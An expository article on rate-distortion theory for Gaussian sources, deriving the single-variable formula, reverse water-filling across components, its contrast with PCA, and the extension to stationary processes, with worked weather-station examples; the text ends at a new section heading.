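# Rate-distortion theory for Gaussian sources: reverse water-filling and what it explains about learned representations

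## What does the rate-distortion function measure, and what is it for one Gaussian variable?

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that deals with approximate description. Its central concept, the rate-distortion function, gives the smallest number of bits that can describe a random quantity within a chosen average error. The theory applies to sound files, photographs and sensor readings, and machine-learning researchers use it to reason about the internal codes that neural networks learn. For most random quantities, the function has no known explicit formula, but there is a short one for a Gaussian (bell-curve) variable with squared error.

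Some error is unavoidable when the quantity is continuous, because a finite number of bits cannot specify an arbitrary real number exactly. Suppose a weather station reports each day's noon temperature as a deviation from the seasonal average, in units that make the variance 1, and the deviations are Gaussian and independent from day to day. The radio link carries one bit per report. The obvious scheme is to send the sign of the deviation. The receiver then records a fixed positive number for "above average" and its negative for "below". The best values are the means of the two halves of the bell curve, about 0.798 and −0.798. Cover and Thomas (1991) work out this case in *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of their textbook. The expected squared error falls from 1 with no message to 1 − 2/π, about 0.363.

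One bit per report can do better than that, down to a limit of 0.25. The station can approach this limit only by collecting many days of readings and encoding them together, even though the readings are independent from day to day.

### Sources, codes and information

The *source* X is the random variable or vector to be described, and the *reconstruction* X̂ is the estimate of X recovered from the description. The *rate* R is the number of bits used to describe one draw from the source. The *distortion* D is the expected squared error between source and reconstruction, summed over coordinates when X is a vector. In the weather example, R is 1 and D is 0.363.

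An *encoder* maps data to a code, and a *decoder* maps the code back to data. A *latent* is one coordinate of the code. An *autoencoder* is an encoder and a decoder, usually both neural networks, trained together so that the decoder's output reproduces the encoder's input. Latents in a neural network are typically real numbers, and a real number of unlimited precision could carry unlimited information. Measuring their information in bits therefore makes sense only when something limits the precision, such as rounding or added noise.

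The *entropy* of a discrete message W, H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), is the average number of bits needed to record it with the best lossless code, to within one bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and a message with M possible values has at most log₂ M. The counterpart for a continuous variable X is the *differential entropy*, h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx. The difference between two differential entropies has a meaning in bits, but a single one is not a count of bits and can be negative. A Gaussian of variance σ² has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²), the largest of any distribution with that variance.

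The *mutual information* I(X; X̂) measures how much the reconstruction reveals about the source. It is the drop in the entropy of X when X̂ is known, h(X) − h(X | X̂), or equivalently the average of log₂[p(x | x̂)/p(x)]. It is zero exactly when X and X̂ are independent.

The *covariance matrix* Σ of a vector source contains, in row i and column j, the expected product of coordinates i and j after subtracting their means. An *eigenvector* of Σ is a direction that Σ scales without turning, and its *eigenvalue* λ is the scaling factor. If we rewrite the source in coordinates along the eigenvectors, the new coordinates are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. These directions are the *components* of the source, and the list of their variances from largest to smallest is its *spectrum*. Uncorrelated components of a Gaussian source are also independent, and the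 change of coordinates is a rotation, which leaves squared error unchanged. We can therefore treat a Gaussian vector with three correlated coordinates as three separate Gaussian variables, with variances of, say, 4, 1 and 0.25, and build the vector theory from the theory of a single Gaussian variable.

### The definition, and the theorem that gives it meaning

The rate-distortion function is the solution of a minimisation problem:

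R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all conditional distributions p(x̂ | x) with E(X − X̂)² ≤ D.

The distribution of X is fixed, and the minimum is over every random map from source to reconstruction that keeps the expected squared error within D. A map that attains the minimum is called a *test channel*. R(D) never increases as D grows, because a looser limit admits more maps. It is also convex, because using each of two maps part of the time averages their expected errors, and the mutual information of the mixture is at most the average of theirs.

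Shannon's coding theorem connects this formula, which contains neither bits nor encoding rules, to the number of bits a real encoder needs. A *block code* of rate R compresses n independent draws from the source together. Its encoder maps the whole block to one of 2^(nR) messages, and its decoder maps each message to one of 2^(nR) stored sequences, the *codebook*. Its distortion is the expected squared error, averaged over the n draws. By the theorem, for every rate above R(D), there are block codes with distortion arbitrarily close to D when n is large enough, and no code of any length with distortion D has a rate below R(D).

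The impossibility half has a short proof. Let W be the message, with M possible values, that leads from X to X̂. Then

log₂ M ≥ H(W) ≥ I(X; W) ≥ I(X; X̂) ≥ R(D).

A message with M possible values has entropy at most log₂ M, so it contains at most log₂ M bits of information about X. The decoder uses only the message, so its output X̂ contains no more information about X than the message does. Because the pair (X, X̂) meets the error limit D, its mutual information is at least R(D), the minimum over all pairs that meet the limit. For a block of n independent draws, the mutual information between the block and its reconstruction is at least the sum of the mutual information between each draw and its reconstruction. Each term in the sum is at least R at that draw's error, and because R is convex, the average of these values is at least R at the average error. The message therefore needs at least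 nR(D) bits.

For the other half, Shannon chose the codebook at random. Each of its 2^(nR) stored sequences consists of n independent draws from the distribution of X̂ that a fixed test channel produces. For a typical source block, one random sequence is a good match with probability about 2^(−nI), where I is the mutual information of the test channel. The chance that all the sequences miss is about (1 − 2^(−nI))^(2^(nR)), which is close to exp(−2^(n(R − I))). If R exceeds I by any fixed margin, this vanishes as n grows. Untypical source blocks are rare by the law of large numbers. Since the random codebook works well on average, at least one particular codebook works well too.

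Cover and Thomas give this proof for sources with finitely many values and a bounded error measure. Squared error on a Gaussian is unbounded, so a rare failure could in principle produce a very large error. For a source with mean zero, the usual fix is to add an all-zero sequence to the codebook, which the encoder uses when it finds no good match. Because the source has finite variance, these rare cases add a vanishing amount to the average error.

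No code can achieve distortion D at a rate below R(D), even one that encodes a single draw. But codes are guaranteed to approach this limit only for long blocks, and the proof doesn't give a usable code. At one bit per draw, its codebook for a block of just 100 draws has 2^100 entries, about 10^30, with no structure to help the search. The weather station's sign scheme, with a distortion of 0.363, is the best possible one-bit description of a single reading. A distortion of 0.25 can be approached only by encoding long blocks of readings together.

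Describing draws jointly takes fewer bits than describing them one at a time for the same distortion, even when the draws are independent. Cover and Thomas explain this geometrically: separate descriptions divide the space of blocks into rectangular boxes, which cover space inefficiently when distortion is the squared distance from the centre. Joint description also saves bits on extreme values. An encoder for single draws must provide for them, but in a long block they make up a predictable small share, so the codebook can leave out blocks with a different share.

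### Shannon, Kolmogorov and after

Claude Shannon introduced the idea in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He argued that transmitting a continuous signal exactly would require a channel of infinite capacity, that nobody needs exact transmission, and that a source can be assigned a definite rate relative to a standard of fidelity. He defined that rate as a minimum of mutual information, stated the coding theorem with a sketch of the random-codebook proof, and worked out one example. Reproducing white noise of power Q and bandwidth W with mean squared error N takes W log₂(Q/N) bits per second. Such a signal amounts to 2W independent Gaussian samples per second, so the rate per sample is ½ log₂(Q/N), which is the rate-distortion formula for one Gaussian variable.

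In their survey *Quantization*, Gray and Neuhoff (1998) likewise call the 1948 work only the beginnings of rate-distortion theory, and they trace ideas similar to quantisation, the conversion of continuous values into discrete ones, back to 1898. Andrei Kolmogorov took up the continuous case in *On the Shannon theory of information transmission* (1956), and Shannon returned to the subject in 1959 with a full treatment of the coding theorem. According to *Kati Marton*, an article on the information theorist's life and work, interest in Shannon's and Kolmogorov's founding papers revived in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when Marton began her career by generalising their results.

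### The formula for one Gaussian variable

Let X be Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². (A known mean changes nothing, because the decoder can add it back at no cost in bits.) Then

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D below σ², and R(D) = 0 for D of σ² or more.

The rate is zero when D ≥ σ², because a decoder that always outputs 0 needs no message and has expected squared error σ². For smaller D, the proof requires a test channel that attains the stated rate and an argument that no other random map with expected squared error at most D achieves a lower rate.

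To build the test channel, it is easiest to work backwards, from the reconstruction to the source. Let X̂ be Gaussian with variance σ² − D, let Z be Gaussian with variance D and independent of X̂, and set

X = X̂ + Z.

The sum of two independent Gaussians is Gaussian and their variances add, so X has variance σ², as it should. The error X − X̂ is just Z, so the expected squared error is D. Once X̂ is known, the only uncertainty left in X is Z, and the mutual information is

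I(X; X̂) = h(X) − h(Z) = ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − ½ log₂(2πeD) = ½ log₂(σ²/D).

With σ² = 1 and D = 0.25, the two differential entropies are 2.05 and 1.05 bits, which differ by exactly 1 bit. So R(D) is at most ½ log₂(σ²/D).

For the lower bound, take any random map at all whose expected squared error is at most D. It may give a discrete X̂, a skewed one, or anything else. If its mutual information is infinite there is nothing to prove. Otherwise write p(x) for the density of the source, p(x | x̂) for the density of the source given the reconstruction under this arbitrary map, and q(x | x̂) for the corresponding density in the construction above, which is a Gaussian centred on x̂ with variance D. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm splits the mutual information into a sum:

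I(X; X̂) = E log₂( p(X | X̂) / q(X | X̂) ) + E log₂( q(X | X̂) / p(X) ).

The average of log₂(p/q), with the average taken under p, is the *relative entropy* of p from q, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q agree. Dropping it leaves a lower bound in which both densities are explicit Gaussians, so that one can simply take the logarithm:

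log₂( q(X | X̂) / p(X) ) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) + ½ log₂(e) · ( X²/σ² − (X − X̂)²/D ).

The last step of the proof is to average. The expectation of X²/σ² is 1, because σ² is the variance of X. The expectation of (X − X̂)²/D is at most 1, because the map satisfies the error limit. The expectation of the bracket is therefore at least zero, so I(X; X̂) is at least ½ log₂(σ²/D).

Equality holds only when the relative entropy is zero, so under any optimal map, X given X̂ = x̂ is Gaussian with mean x̂ and variance D. This means X is X̂ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance D. Since X is Gaussian with variance σ², X̂ must be Gaussian with variance σ² − D, and the optimal test channel is therefore unique.

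Cover and Thomas derive the same bound more quickly using differential entropies. They write I(X; X̂) as h(X) − h(X − X̂ | X̂), because subtracting a known x̂ only shifts the density. Dropping the conditioning on X̂ cannot lower the entropy of the error, so the mutual information is at least h(X) − h(X − X̂). An error with mean square at most D has entropy at most ½ log₂(2πeD), the Gaussian value, and the bound follows. This derivation shows that a code loses bits if its error depends statistically on its reconstruction, and loses more if the error is not Gaussian. The sign scheme has both faults. For positive readings, its error is never below −0.798 but can be large in the other direction, as when a reading of 3 is reconstructed as 0.798, an error of 2.2.

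The last step of the lower bound used only the variance of X, but an earlier step used its Gaussian density, p(x). For other distributions, the formula gives only a one-sided bound, not an equality.

### The test channel run forwards

An encoder starts from the source, so the forward direction is the one to compare with real systems. Because X and X̂ are jointly Gaussian, X̂ given X is a multiple of X plus independent Gaussian noise:

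X̂ = (1 − D/σ²) X + N, where N has variance D(1 − D/σ²).

The multiplier, or *gain*, is (σ² − D)/σ², the covariance of X and X̂ divided by the variance of X. The variance of X̂ is σ² − D. Of this, (σ² − D)²/σ² comes from X, and the remaining D − D²/σ² is the noise variance. So the optimal map shrinks the source towards zero and then adds noise. Shrinking contributes D²/σ² to the error and the noise contributes D − D²/σ², which add up to D.

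For σ² = 1 the numbers run as follows.

| Rate (bits) | Distortion D | Gain | Noise variance | Source variance over D (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.01 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 6.02 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0.0586 | 12.04 |

The noise variance is zero when the rate is zero, since the output is then a constant. It rises to a peak at a rate of half a bit, then falls back toward zero as the description becomes more precise. A rate of half a bit per draw means 50 bits for a block of 100 draws.

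The noise N describes statistically how the chosen codeword differs from a shrunken copy of the source, for a single draw from a long block. A block code adds no actual noise, because its encoder is deterministic and its codebook is a fixed list. Noise is literally added only in systems that inject randomness on purpose, as some learned encoders do.

The last column of the table contains a rule of thumb that engineers use constantly. Solving the formula for D gives

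D = σ² · 2^(−2R),

so each extra bit divides the squared error by 4. Engineers measure ratios of power in decibels, ten times the logarithm to base 10, and ten times log₁₀ 4 is 6.02. Each bit per draw is therefore worth about 6 dB. On the Gaussian curve the rule is exact from the first fraction of a bit. Lecture notes from MIT derive the same 6.02 dB per bit for a much cruder device, a quantiser that rounds each value to an evenly spaced grid, but there the rule is valid only at high rates. A crude quantiser can thus match the slope of the ideal curve and still lie a fixed distance above it.

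### Why the reconstruction varies less than the source

The optimal reconstruction X̂ varies less than the source: its variance is σ² − D, which at one bit is three quarters of the source variance. With no information the best output is the mean, which has no spread, and a little information moves the best output only slightly away from it. Under squared error, the best reconstruction is the average of all source values compatible with the message, and the error is uncorrelated with this average. (If they were correlated, multiplying the output by a constant slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error.) Variances of uncorrelated variables add, so the variance of the source is the variance of the reconstruction plus D. The same is true of the sign scheme, where the reconstruction has variance 0.798² = 0.637 and the error has variance 0.363.

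A block of n draws can be treated as a single point in n-dimensional space. Its squared distance from the origin is the sum of n independent squares, which for large n is close to its mean nσ², so nearly every source block lies near a sphere of radius √(nσ²). For the same reason, each codeword lies near a smaller sphere of radius √(n(σ² − D)). The distance from a source block to its codeword is about √(nD). With n = 100, σ² = 1 and one bit per draw, the source sphere has radius 10, the codeword sphere has radius 8.66, and the distance between a block and its codeword is 5. These three lengths form a right triangle because 75 + 25 = 100, which is the variance split σ² = (σ² − D) + D multiplied by n. The codewords all lie inside the source sphere, so none of them looks like a typical output of the source.

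Covering the outer sphere also takes the fewest codewords when they lie on the inner one. A ball of radius 5 around a codeword cuts a round cap out of the source sphere, and the encoder can use that codeword for every block in the cap. The cap is widest when the plane through its rim passes through the ball's centre, which happens when the codeword lies at radius 8.66. The cap then reaches 30 degrees from its middle to its edge. A codeword on the source sphere itself, at radius 10, covers a cap of only 29 degrees. In 100 dimensions, the smaller cap has about a twenty-fifth of the area, so a codebook of such codewords would need about 25 times as many entries.

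Cover and Thomas use the same picture to find the rate by comparing volumes. Covering a ball of radius √(nσ²) with balls of radius √(nD) takes at least as many small balls as the ratio of the volumes, which is the ratio of the radii to the power n, or (σ²/D)^(n/2). The base-2 logarithm of this number, divided by n, is ½ log₂(σ²/D). In the example, the ratio of radii is 2, the count is 2^100, and the rate is one bit per draw. Comparing volumes gives only a lower bound on the number of balls. The coding theorem shows that about this many are enough, because the overlaps add nothing to the rate per draw as n grows to infinity.

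### The price of a little more precision

The Gaussian rate-distortion curve is strictly convex, so a code wastes bits when it gives identically distributed draws different average errors. Suppose a code for variance 1 gives half the draws in a block an error of 0.1 and the other half an error of 0.4. The average error is 0.25, but the average rate is at least 1.16 bits per draw, compared with 1 bit for a code that gives every draw an error of 0.25.

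When the draws have different variances, the important quantity is the slope of the curve. Differentiating ½ log₂(σ²/D) with respect to D gives −1/(2D ln 2) bits per unit of squared error, or −1/(2D) in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At a given D, the slope does not depend on the variance σ². Describing a variable to within a squared error of 0.25 takes 2 bits if its variance is 4 and 1 bit if its variance is 1, but reducing the error from 0.25 to 0.24 takes about 0.03 more bits in both cases.

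## How should the error be shared among several Gaussian components?

When a Gaussian source has several components, the limit D applies to their total error. The best way to divide it follows from the slope of the one-variable curve. For a component with error Dᵢ, the slope is −1/(2Dᵢ) nats per unit of squared error, whatever the component's variance. If one component has an error of 0.6 and another has 0.4, raising the smaller error slightly and lowering the larger one by the same amount reduces the total rate, because the curve is steeper at the smaller error. The rate keeps falling until the two errors are equal. The exception is a component whose variance is already below the common error. It gets no bits, and its error equals its variance. Engineers call this rule *reverse water-filling*, and the common error is the *water level*, θ.

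Suppose the weather station has three instruments. Two thermometers on opposite sides of a hill report deviations with variance 2.5 each and covariance 1.5. A third instrument, independent of both, has variance 0.25. The spectrum of the covariance matrix is then 4, 1, 0.25. The first eigenvector weights the two thermometers equally, the second takes their difference, and the third is the third instrument alone. A decoder that receives nothing has a total error of 5.25.

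### From correlated coordinates to separate components

We can write the covariance matrix as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are unit-length eigenvectors and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the variances λ_i, and define Y = UᵀX and Ŷ = UᵀX̂. This rotation leaves squared error unchanged, and it is reversible, so I(Y; Ŷ) = I(X; X̂). Every random map from X to X̂ therefore corresponds to a random map from Y to Ŷ with the same rate and distortion, so X and Y have the same rate-distortion function.

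*On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) describes the rotation as converting correlations between coordinates into differences in variance between components, and these differences save bits. Describing each thermometer separately to within an error of 0.5 takes ½ log₂(2.5/0.5) = 1.16 bits, or 2.32 bits for both. Describing their two components to within 0.5 each takes 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 bits, for the same total error of 1. The 0.32 bits saved are the mutual information between the thermometers, which the separate descriptions include twice.

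The components of Y are independent, and this allows us to split the mutual information. The chain rule for differential entropy gives

I(Y; Ŷ) = Σ h(Y_i) − Σ h(Y_i | Y_1, …, Y_{i−1}, Ŷ) ≥ Σ [h(Y_i) − h(Y_i | Ŷ_i)] = Σ I(Y_i; Ŷ_i).

The first sum uses independence. The inequality holds because dropping conditions never lowers entropy, and it becomes an equality when the map handles each component separately, with independent noise. By the result for one variable, each term on the right is at least ½ log(λ_i/D_i), where D_i is the error of component i. Each component's own test channel attains this bound, so we only have to choose the D_i.

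This separation holds for any two independent sources whose distortions add, whether or not they are Gaussian. The rate-distortion function of the pair is the smallest sum of the two separate functions over all ways of dividing the error between the sources, a result that Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) set as an exercise in *Information Theory*. Coding each source separately, with the error divided to minimize this sum, is therefore optimal in the limit of long blocks.

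### The minimisation

The problem is to minimise the rate Σ ½ ln(λ_i/D_i), in nats, subject to Σ D_i = D and D_i ≤ λ_i. We cap D_i at λ_i because an error of λ_i already requires no bits, so a larger error would use up more of D without lowering the rate.

Introduce a multiplier μ for the total and a multiplier ν_i for each cap:

L = Σ ½ ln(λ_i/D_i) + μ(Σ D_i − D) + Σ ν_i(D_i − λ_i).

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend Lagrange's method to inequalities. They require ν_i ≥ 0, and they require ν_i to be zero unless component i is exactly at its cap. Setting the derivative of L with respect to D_i to zero gives

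1/(2D_i) = μ + ν_i.

If D_i is below λ_i, then ν_i = 0 and D_i = 1/(2μ), which is the same number for every such component. Call it θ. If D_i equals λ_i, then 1/(2λ_i) = μ + ν_i ≥ μ, so λ_i is at most θ. Both cases fit one formula, and the rest follows by substitution:

- D_i = min(λ_i, θ)
- D = Σ min(λ_i, θ)
- R(D) = Σ ½ log₂⁺(λ_i/θ)

Here log₂⁺ stands for the logarithm where it is positive and for zero otherwise. A component with λ_i above θ is *active*.

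The objective is strictly convex and the constraints are linear, so the KKT conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, and the solution is unique. Wang and Gündüz (2026) show in *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* that the level θ is also unique. As θ rises from zero to the largest variance, Σ min(λ_i, θ) increases continuously and strictly from zero to the total variance, so it equals each D in that range exactly once.

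The slope of the curve takes one more line. With k active components, lowering θ by a small amount dθ lowers D by k dθ and raises R by k dθ/(2θ) nats. The number k cancels:

dR/dD = −1/(2θ) nats per unit of squared error.

The slope does not jump when a component becomes active, because θ changes continuously. The multiplier μ equals 1/(2θ), which is the number of nats saved per unit of added total error, for small increases.

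At θ = 0.5, the example has errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so D = 1.25 and the rate is ½ log₂ 8 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 bits. At this point, lowering the error of either active component raises the rate by 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, per unit of error removed. Changing the errors of the two active components to 0.4 and 0.6 keeps D the same but raises the rate to 2.03 bits. Starting to describe the variance-0.25 component would add 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2 nats per unit of error removed, twice as much as for the active components, so it stays undescribed.

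Other ways of spending 2 bits on the same source leave more error:

| Bits on variances 4, 1, 0.25 | Errors | Total D |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.25, 1, 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 1.59, 0.40, 0.10 | 2.08 |

The even split does worst because it takes bits from the component with the most variance and uses them to refine one that would contribute little error even with no bits.

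### Finding the level, and why the filling is "reverse"

To find θ for a given D, we sort the variances from largest to smallest and first assume that all n components are active, which gives θ = D/n. If this exceeds the smallest variance, we assign that component its full variance as error, subtract it from D, and divide the remainder equally among the other components. We repeat this until θ is below every remaining variance. For D = 1.25, three active components would give θ = 0.417, which exceeds the smallest variance, 0.25. Setting aside 0.25 leaves 1.0 for two components, so θ = 0.5, which is below the smallest remaining variance, 1.

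If the total rate R is fixed instead, the level θ for k active components is the geometric mean of their variances times 2^(−2R/k). With R = 2 and all three components active, the geometric mean is 1 and θ is 0.397, again above the smallest variance, 0.25. The corresponding rates are 1.67, 0.67 and −0.33 bits. Setting the negative rate to zero would leave a total of 2.33 bits, which exceeds R, so the level must be recomputed for the two remaining components. This gives θ = 0.5 and rates of 1.5 and 0.5 bits.

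*Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues, 2024) gives the equation for θ in a form where the sum of λ_i − θ over the active components equals the total variance minus D. This sum is the total variance of the reconstruction. In the example, it is 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, which equals 5.25 − 1.25.

The word "reverse" comes from a comparison with a problem about noisy channels. A transmitter has a fixed total power to divide among several Gaussian channels, each with its own noise level, and wants the largest total rate. *Parallel Gaussian Channels* (Xie) gives the best power for channel n as (ν − p_n)⁺, where p_n is the channel's noise level and ν is a level common to all channels. If the noise levels form the uneven floor of a tank, the power is water poured in up to height ν, and channels whose floor is above the surface get no power. In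 the source problem, the columns are variances, and the water covers the part of each column that the decoder will not recover. Bits go to the columns that rise above the surface, so more water means fewer bits.

### Components switch on one at a time

Lowering the level in the example gives the whole curve.

| Water level θ | Bits on variance 4 | Bits on variance 1 | Bits on variance 0.25 | Total R | Total D |
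|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.125 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.375 |

The first bit goes entirely to the variance-4 component. When θ falls below 1, the variance-1 component becomes active, and the two share each further bit equally until θ falls below 0.25, after 3 bits in total. The last component then joins them, and each new bit splits three ways. An extra bit divides the water level by 4 with one component active, by 2 with two, and by 1.59 with three.

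Qian and colleagues derive how this curve behaves at both ends. Near zero rate, only the component with the largest variance gets bits, and removing a small amount ε of error takes about ε/(2λ_max) nats. In the example, reducing D from 5.25 to 5.15 takes about 0.0125 nats, or 0.018 bits. At very low distortion, all n components are active and each has an error of D/n, so differences in variance affect only the rates.

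### What a single level depends on

All components share one level because a single limit applies to their total error. The argument extends to more varied data. Wang and Gündüz consider draws of several types, where each type is Gaussian with its own covariance and both the encoder and the decoder know the type of each draw. A type's frequency scales its contributions to the average rate and the average error equally, so the frequency cancels from the optimality condition and all types share the same θ. Sinha, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Bounds for Heterogeneous Random Fields on Finite Lattices*, find that the best division of the error also sets one level across the regions of a physical simulation when those regions have different statistics.

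When different parts of the source have separate error limits, a single water level is no longer enough. In *Implicit and Explicit Formulas of the Joint RDF*, Stylianou, Charalambous and Charalambous (2025) study two correlated Gaussian vectors, each with its own limit. The solution needs two water-filling variables, even when the limits are equal. When one limit is much looser than the other, describing one vector may be enough, since its reconstruction also predicts the other vector. For example, suppose one thermometer has an error limit of 0.5 and the other a limit of 2. Describing the first to within 0.5 takes 1.16 bits. Multiplying its reconstruction by 0.6, the correlation between the thermometers, gives an estimate of the second with an error of 1.78. This is within the limit of 2, so the second thermometer needs no bits of its own.

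The bit allocation also depends on the choice of units. Recording the third instrument in units half as large doubles its readings and raises its variance from 0.25 to 1. At θ = 0.5 it then gets half a bit instead of none, though the instrument hasn't changed. Reverse water-filling allocates bits by variance, which measures a component's importance only if equal squared errors are equally harmful in every component.

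### The test channel for a vector

Each active component has the test channel of a single Gaussian variable, with D replaced by θ:

Ŷ_i = (1 − θ/λ_i) Y_i + N_i, where N_i has variance θ(1 − θ/λ_i).

The noises are independent of one another and of the source. For an inactive component, Ŷ_i equals the component's mean, which is 0 if the component has zero mean. Multiplying Ŷ by U returns the reconstruction to the original coordinates. At θ = 0.5 the numbers are as follows.

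| Variance | Rate (bits) | Error | Gain | Noise variance | Reconstruction variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.4375 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction has a more uneven spectrum than the source, because subtracting the same θ from every variance removes a larger fraction of the small ones. The ratio between the two largest variances rises from 4 in the source to 7 in the reconstruction, and the smallest variance falls to zero.

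Stylianou and colleagues express the rate through the error's covariance matrix, Σ_E, as ½ log(det Σ / det Σ_E). Polyanskiy and Wu give a version of the theorem in which a matrix Δ limits the error covariance in every direction. If Δ does not exceed Σ in any direction, the rate is ½ log(det Σ / det Δ). Under a limit on the total error, the rate is therefore lowest when the error covariance has the largest possible determinant. Among matrices with a given trace (the sum of the diagonal, here the total error), a multiple of the identity has the largest determinant, so the ideal error is the same in every direction. Reverse water-filling comes as close to this as it can without the error exceeding Σ in any direction.

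At θ = 0.5, both components have an error of 0.5, so the two thermometers' errors are equal and uncorrelated. At θ = 2, only the variance-4 component is active. The decoder leaves out the difference between the thermometers, and the error in that direction cannot exceed 1, so each thermometer has an error of 1.5 and the two errors have a covariance of 0.5.

### Why this is not the same as keeping the top principal components

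Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the same eigenvectors. It usually compresses data by keeping the k components with the largest variances exactly and discarding the rest, so its error is the sum of the discarded variances. In the example, keeping only the variance-4 component gives an error of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Reverse water-filling reaches the same error with 2 bits, while PCA keeps a real number at full precision, which requires infinitely many bits.

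PCA limits only the number of dimensions, so there is no reason to transmit a retained component imperfectly. In rate-distortion theory the number of bits is limited, and the last bits used to describe the variance-4 component very precisely would remove less error than the first bits used on the variance-1 component. The best code therefore describes both imperfectly. Its gains fall gradually with variance, from 0.875 to 0.5 to 0, whereas PCA's gains are all either 1 or 0.

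Reverse water-filling and PCA drop the same directions first. However, the water level sets both the number of active components and the precision of each, whereas PCA leaves the number of components, k, to the user and doesn't set their precision. *SPECTRA* (2026), a method for compressing the stored activations of language models, derives its bit allocation from the same equal-error condition as reverse water-filling, for quantisers that work on one coordinate at a time. It describes coordinates with zero bits as "the continuous bridge to rank reduction".

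### Adding the same noise to every component

An encoder that simply adds noise of variance θ to all the components and leaves the remaining processing to the decoder comes close to the optimum but does not reach it, even though every active component has the same error at the optimum.

If we add noise of variance 0.5 to each component, the mutual information between a component and its noisy copy is ½ log₂(1 + λ_i/0.5). This gives 1.58, 0.79 and 0.29 bits for the three components, or 2.67 bits in total. In matrix form the total is ½ log₂ det(I + Σ/0.5), which is the *coding rate* of the source at θ = 0.5. The best decoder multiplies each noisy value by λ_i/(λ_i + 0.5) and has an error of 0.5λ_i/(λ_i + 0.5). The three errors are 0.444, 0.333 and 0.167, which add up to 0.944. Reverse water-filling achieves the same total error with θ = 0.347 and 2.53 bits.

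The extra 0.14 bits arise because the errors differ between components. The decoder's estimate is always more accurate than the raw noisy value, and the improvement is largest for components with small variance, so these components end up with the smallest errors. The component with variance 0.25 gets 0.29 bits when it should get none.

How much this matters depends on the noise level. With noise of variance 0.05, well below all three variances, the noisy encoder uses only 0.006 bits more than the optimum, out of 6.7. With noise of variance 4, it uses 0.70 bits to reach an error of 3.04, while the optimum is 0.58 bits, so about a sixth of the rate is wasted.

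Equal noise does become optimal if the encoder first shrinks each component by the right amount. In *Achieving the Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function by Prediction*, Zamir, Kochman and Erez write the test channel in a form that multiplies component i by √(1 − θ/λ_i), adds noise of variance θ, and multiplies by √(1 − θ/λ_i) again. The first multiplication reduces the component's variance to λ_i − θ, so the mutual information is ½ log(1 + (λ_i − θ)/θ) = ½ log(λ_i/θ), as required. In the example, the multipliers are 0.935, 0.707 and 0. The zero multiplier removes the variance-0.25 component before noise is added, so that component gets no bits.

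### Sources that continue in time

So far, successive draws have been independent. For a *stationary* Gaussian process, one whose statistics do not change over time, neighbouring samples are correlated and the same theory applies to a long block of them. The covariance matrix of the block depends only on the time between samples. As the block grows, its eigenvectors approach sine waves, and its eigenvalues approach the values of the *power spectrum* S(f), the variance of the process at frequency f. The sums over components become integrals over frequencies from −½ to ½ cycles per sample:

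D = ∫ min(θ, S(f)) df and R = ∫ ½ log₂⁺(S(f)/θ) df,

with both quantities now per sample.

*Dispersion of Gaussian Sources with Memory* (Taşçı and Kostina, 2026) traces how this result developed. Kolmogorov found the spectral formula, and Robert Gallager later proved the coding theorem that connects it to the number of bits a code needs. Toby Berger treated the Wiener process (Brownian motion), which is not stationary, and Robert Gray extended the result to a wide class of nonstationary processes. Taşçı and Kostina show that for autoregressive processes, in which each sample is a weighted sum of earlier ones plus fresh noise, the formula for a block of n samples differs from its limit by order 1/n.

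Suppose the noon temperatures from a single thermometer have variance 1, as before, but the correlation between two days is 0.9 raised to the number of days between them. The power spectrum falls from 19 at the slowest frequencies to 0.053 at the fastest. With independent days, an error of 0.25 requires 1 bit per day. For the correlated process, the same error corresponds to a water level of about 0.76 and requires about 0.17 bits per day. The active frequencies are those slower than about one cycle in 12 days, so the code describes these slow swings in temperature and omits the faster ones.

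When the error is small enough that θ is below the whole spectrum, every frequency is active, D equals θ, and the rate simplifies to ½ log₂(P/D), where P is the exponential of the average of ln S(f). Zamir and colleagues use the classical result that P is also the variance of the error in predicting the next sample from the entire past. Here, the best prediction for tomorrow is 0.9 times today's value, so P is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. An error of 0.05 takes 0.96 bits per day, compared with 2.16 if the days were independent.

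This suggests encoding only the prediction errors. However, Zamir and colleagues cite a proof by Kim and Berger that this cannot reach the limit if the encoder predicts from the exact past, which the decoder does not have. Zamir and colleagues instead predict from the noisy past available to the decoder, and place this step between two filters that act as the pair of multipliers above. Their scheme attains R(D) at every distortion, as long as a good block code replaces the added noise.

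### Spectra that fall as a power law

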